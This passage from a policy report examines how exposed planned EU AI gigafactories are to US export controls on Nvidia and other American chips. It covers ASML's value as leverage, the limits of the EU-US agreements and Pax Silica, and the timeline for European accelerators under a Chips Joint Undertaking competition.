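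The table below assumes that the US government has barred American companies from delivering hardware, software and support to EU operators. No EU data centre has been through this, so the entries are inferences from how such sites work.

| Part of the site | First weeks | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | Keep working | Fewer each year as they fail |
| Installed software | Keeps working | Falls behind new models and methods |
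| Paid software licences | Run until they expire | Operator has to switch to open software |
| Updates | Little effect | Security holes and faults stay open |
| Spare parts | Operator uses its stock | Operator strips some machines to repair others |
| Expansion | Stops | Site stays at its current size |

Accelerators normally run without needing Nvidia's authorization for each calculation. The critics do not document any way to switch off installed chips remotely, or any location check that would stop them from working in the EU, and their argument does not depend on either. But if future chips had such a function, a cut-off could stop a site immediately, so European buyers have good reason to demand a contractual guarantee against it.

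Without remote disabling, the decline would be gradual. At an illustrative failure rate of 5% a year, with no replacements, a site that started with 13,800 processors would still have about 10,700 after five years. By then the larger problem would probably be competitors elsewhere using much faster chips. Security could become urgent sooner, because a site that serves many customers on shared machines cannot leave serious software faults unrepaired for long. European engineers could maintain open-source programs without the supplier, but they could not easily repair Nvidia's closed software.

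Europe could lose some of its chip supply without a complete export ban. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped deliveries to 17 member states without affecting the chips they already had. In autumn 2025 Defence24 argued that a shortage alone might lead Washington to put American buyers first, and pointed to a bill then before Congress that would have required chipmakers to fill domestic orders before exporting. European sites would then have to wait, even if Washington did not intend to harm them.

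The gigafactories are most exposed to a halt in chip deliveries between their two phases. A medium-sized site can open with as little as a third of its planned minimum capacity and a large one with as little as 40%, so most of the chips would still be on order. If deliveries stopped then, the site could be stuck at that size, with a building and grid connection meant for up to three times the capacity. It would also miss the expansion on which most of its EU funding depends.

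## The case for building with American chips now

Defenders of the gigafactories accept that the chips will be American. They argue that no country makes advanced chips alone, and that Europe needs computing power years before it could have its own accelerators. The Commission adds that agreements with Washington can secure the supply.

### Importing chips instead of making them

Christopher Cytera of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, supports more computing capacity but objects to treating imported technology as a failure. In *Europe’s Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?*, Cytera (2026) points out that a gigafactory, despite its name, uses chips and doesn't make them. Those chips depend on American designers, Asian factories, German optics and Japanese materials. Since no country could reproduce the whole chain, Cytera would judge an investment by whether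 it makes Europe "harder to bypass". His example is NanoIC, a €2.5 billion pilot line at the Belgian research centre imec, where companies can test new manufacturing techniques before they commit to mass production.

The Brussels think tank Bruegel calls this approach sovereignty through indispensability. Its *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026) argues that self-sufficiency is out of reach because advanced plants need enormous capital, suppliers that have gathered in Asia over decades, and know-how that Taiwan and South Korea have little interest in sharing. Intel cancelled its planned factory in Magdeburg in July 2025, mainly because too few customers had committed to it. Even a plant in Europe doesn't guarantee supply. In autumn 2025, European carmakers panicked when China blocked exports of chips that Dutch-based Nexperia had made in Hamburg and sent to Dongguan for packaging.

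The Commission's main argument is urgency. Virkkunen called access to computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity", as quoted in eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. Mistral already trains large models in Europe on American chips. It used 3,800 Nvidia processors in its European data centres to train Mistral Large 4, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). If these were GB300s, they equal about 17,300 H100s in computing power, less than the smallest gigafactory must have when it opens.

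The strongest argument for urgency is that, without the gigafactories, few European developers would wait for a European accelerator. Most would probably rent Nvidia chips from an American cloud company, and so depend on the United States for the operator as well as the processor. A European site with American chips can still improve control over data and customer access, as BTW Media argues. It also offers some protection against a sudden order from Washington. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw its best models in June 2026, customers lost access at once, but an open model on chips already installed in Europe would have kept running.

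But Cytera's support is conditional on paying users and open software. Without paying users, he warns, a subsidised site would do little more than spend heavily with American suppliers. He wants open software so that no single supplier becomes indispensable to Europe.

### Whether ASML gives Europe leverage

ASML is the obvious test of the claim that Europe can protect itself by being a supplier that is hard to replace. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and every leading Nvidia and AMD processor depends on its equipment. Bruegel argues that such a position lets Europe influence other countries' plans, threaten retaliation and give its partners a reason to keep supplying it.

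If Washington capped chip exports to Europe, the Dutch government could respond by stopping EUV deliveries to TSMC and American chipmakers. Their existing machines would keep running for a while, but the companies could not expand, and a lack of parts and servicing would eventually cut production. That would badly hurt Nvidia and the American AI industry, but it would also hurt Europe, because TSMC makes the accelerators that the gigafactories need. ASML would lose most of its business. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) reports that less than 1% of the company's 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion came from Europe. ASML builds the essential light source for each machine in San Diego, so the US government could retaliate by withholding it.

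The EU couldn't carry out such a threat itself. Its dual-use export rules apply to all member states, but national governments decide on licences, so the Netherlands would have to act and would take most of the damage. The Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* proposes coordinating these decisions at EU level, with a list of retaliatory measures prepared in advance and a solidarity fund for the companies affected. Bruegel would rather leave the decisions with national governments but have them consult one another and the Commission.

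So far the United States has mostly been the one putting pressure on Europe. The Dutch government licensed ASML to export an EUV machine to China in 2018, but let the licence lapse in 2019 after American lobbying, before ASML had shipped the machine. In June 2023 it also restricted exports of the most advanced of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Four months later the United States restricted older DUV models as well, as van der Lugt recounts in *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* (2024). To do so, it lowered the minimum share of American technology that brings such a machine under US law from 25% to zero.

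Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls directly to their companies' machines. A draft, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), would also ban servicing equipment at listed plants. ASML has a lot to lose, since China provided 27% of its revenue in 2025 according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, while Bruegel puts the share of sales at 33%.

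The Dutch foreign ministry called measures reaching beyond US borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten sought support from other European governments (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). These are attempts to persuade a stronger partner. If the Netherlands has not openly threatened to withhold EUV machines to protect ASML's own sales, it is unlikely to do so for a data centre in Spain or Poland.

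ASML may still have some deterrent value. Features and Targets' *Challenges to Chokepoints* notes that nobody has tested empirically how far middle powers can use positions like ASML's. ASML probably makes a complete American ban on chip exports to Europe less likely, because both sides would suffer so much. It offers little protection against a quota, a delay or a new licence condition, since retaliation would hurt Europe more than the measure itself.

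### What the agreements promise

The Commission relies on three sets of documents to secure its chip supply. The first is the trade statement that the EU and the United States issued on 21 August 2025, the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), in which the EU "intends" to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. It sets no deadline for the chips, although the same paragraph gives 2028 for energy purchases. The EU also plans to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". An EU official called this a key term, according to Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025).

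In return, the United States promises only that it "will endeavour to facilitate" the exports once the EU has put those security requirements in place. A European buyer could follow every security rule and still have no right to buy the chips. The statement is not legally binding on either side, as the German Marshall Fund's *Trade explainer* (2025) points out, so the EU would not breach a treaty by buying less than $40 billion.

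The Commission has read more into the joint statement than it contains. In early June 2026 it told the member states that the statement guaranteed the EU's access to advanced chips, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. But it also said it would ask Washington to confirm access "without any export restrictions", which it would hardly need to do if the statement had already settled the matter.

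The United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative on the supply of AI chips, minerals and related technology, in December 2025. Several EU governments moved to join on their own, which put pressure on the Commission to sign for the whole bloc, according to Euronews (2026). France and others wanted assurances that the initiative would not divide the member states or limit the EU's freedom to set its own rules. The Commission signed on 25 June 2026, hoping for better coordination and new business for European companies (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

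On chips, the declaration says only that its signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology. The full text, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, contains no quantities, delivery dates or limits on export controls. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the document a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new chip policy. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the practical benefit on offer as "concierge" help with buying American AI products.

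The declaration does little to restrain Washington, as two events in 2026 show. On the day the Commission signed, the order that had made Anthropic withdraw its best models was still in force. In November, BIS introduced chip licences for countries including Singapore, which had joined Pax Silica at the start.

The Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, which the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform presents as a way to ensure "seamless access" to hardware. BTW Media stresses that the letters are not purchase orders and set no allocations, prices or delivery schedules. They may help a consortium that has never ordered thousands of accelerators get the suppliers' attention. But even with a firm contract, Nvidia could not lawfully deliver if the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required an export licence and refused to grant it.

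None of these documents guarantees delivery or prevents new controls. For now, Europe is better protected by the US interest in selling chips, since American companies earn money from European orders and the US government wants its allies to build on American technology. Those interests helped to end the AI Diffusion Rule, but they could weaken if chips became scarce or US-European relations worsened.

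### European alternatives and when they could arrive

The nearest alternative to Nvidia is AMD, which already supplies the LUMI and Hunter supercomputers. EuroHPC JU has also chosen AMD accelerators for Alice Recoque, a very large supercomputer planned near Paris. But AMD is also a US company, so buying its chips does not reduce dependence on US jurisdiction.

EuroHPC JU also funds European processor design through the DARE project (Digital Autonomy with RISC-V in Europe). The project, led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, began in March 2025 with €240 million for its first three years. RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions, so designers can use it without buying a licence from a company such as Arm. DARE originally planned three chips: an accelerator for science and AI from Openchip in Spain, a chip for running AI models from Axelera AI in the Netherlands, and a general-purpose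 processor from Codasip in Germany.

Other European designs are further along, but none is yet an established rival to Nvidia's. The French company SiPearl sent its Rhea1 chip to TSMC for production in 2025, but the chip is a central processor that works alongside accelerators. Axelera's first product, Metis, is mainly for devices such as cameras and industrial computers. Another French company, VSORA, designed its Jotunn8 to run AI models in data centres and also relies on TSMC for manufacturing. US export rules can still apply to accelerators made by TSMC, whoever designs them.

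To bring such chips into data centres, the Chips Joint Undertaking, an EU body that funds semiconductor development, opened a competition in July 2026. Ceccarelli and colleagues presented it as a series of eliminations:

| Stage | What happens | EU money | Indicative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip demonstrators | Up to ten teams mount working chips on circuit boards and run the same tests | €10 million | 10 months |
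| Complete racks | The best teams, perhaps four, build full racks with cooling, networking and software | about €60 million | 17 months |
| Pilot purchase | AI factories and European cloud companies buy and install small clusters | €70 million, including up to €10 million for evaluation and administration | 15 months |

To enter the competition, a company must already have sent its design to a chip factory, which doesn't have to be in Europe, and must have samples by about the end of 2026. Teams that do well in the tests receive a label, which they need to enter the rack stage. The tests cover speed, energy use, price and software, and the future buyers help design them. This should keep the competition from rewarding a European chip that nobody wants to use.

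The EU is providing about €140 million for the competition, and the organisers expect the participating states to match it, for a total of up to €280 million. That total is less than 3% of the €10 billion in public money planned for the gigafactories, and the EU's share is about 14% of the EU funding already secured for them. However, the competition pays for development, while the gigafactory money pays for computing time. The pilot purchases will still be tiny. Their €60 million would buy only 600 to 1,200 Nvidia processors at €50,000 to €100,000 each, and the organisers want to divide the money among two or three groups of buyers.

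The competition takes 42 months from early 2027, so the pilots would end around mid-2030. The rack tests would end in about spring 2029. By then the first gigafactories should be open, and some may already have ordered chips for their second phase. The timetable therefore supports using American chips in the first phase, and probably for most of the second. European accelerators have a more realistic chance when operators replace their first machines in the early 2030s, if the operators' software isn't tied to CUDA by then.

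### Reserving some orders for European chips

Critics reply that European chips will never be ready if every large order goes to Nvidia. They want the gigafactories to reserve part of their purchases for European designs. Bruegel cites a March 2026 report that France wanted the sites to test European technology. It also says that Poland, Austria and Lithuania expect European production to meet some of the demand soon.

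The tender permits consortia to buy European chips but does not require it. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, part of the hardware procurement "may be dedicated" to European start-ups and scale-ups. A consortium that buys no European chips gives up some quality points at most. The Commission's proposed Chips Act 2.0 also aims to stimulate demand for European chips, according to SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026), which names gigafactories among the intended uses. But the first consortia will probably choose their chips before it becomes law.

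Bruegel advises caution about rules that favour European suppliers, because such rules distort the market, create paperwork and may achieve little where public purchasing plays a small role. The last objection is weaker for the gigafactories, because public bodies are their first guaranteed customers. These bodies could order some of their computing time on European chips and pay extra for it, while the operator chose the hardware for everyone else. Intel's experience in Magdeburg also supports caution, since a subsidy could not save a plant that lacked customers.

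A 5% quota for European chips would cover 30,000 H100-equivalents of the seven sites' combined minimum capacity, more than the whole of JUPITER. No European designer has delivered AI accelerators on that scale, so a fixed quota in the first phase could leave sites with unfinished hardware or empty racks. A quota that took effect only once a chip had passed the Chips Joint Undertaking's tests would avoid that risk and still offer designers a much larger market than the pilots.
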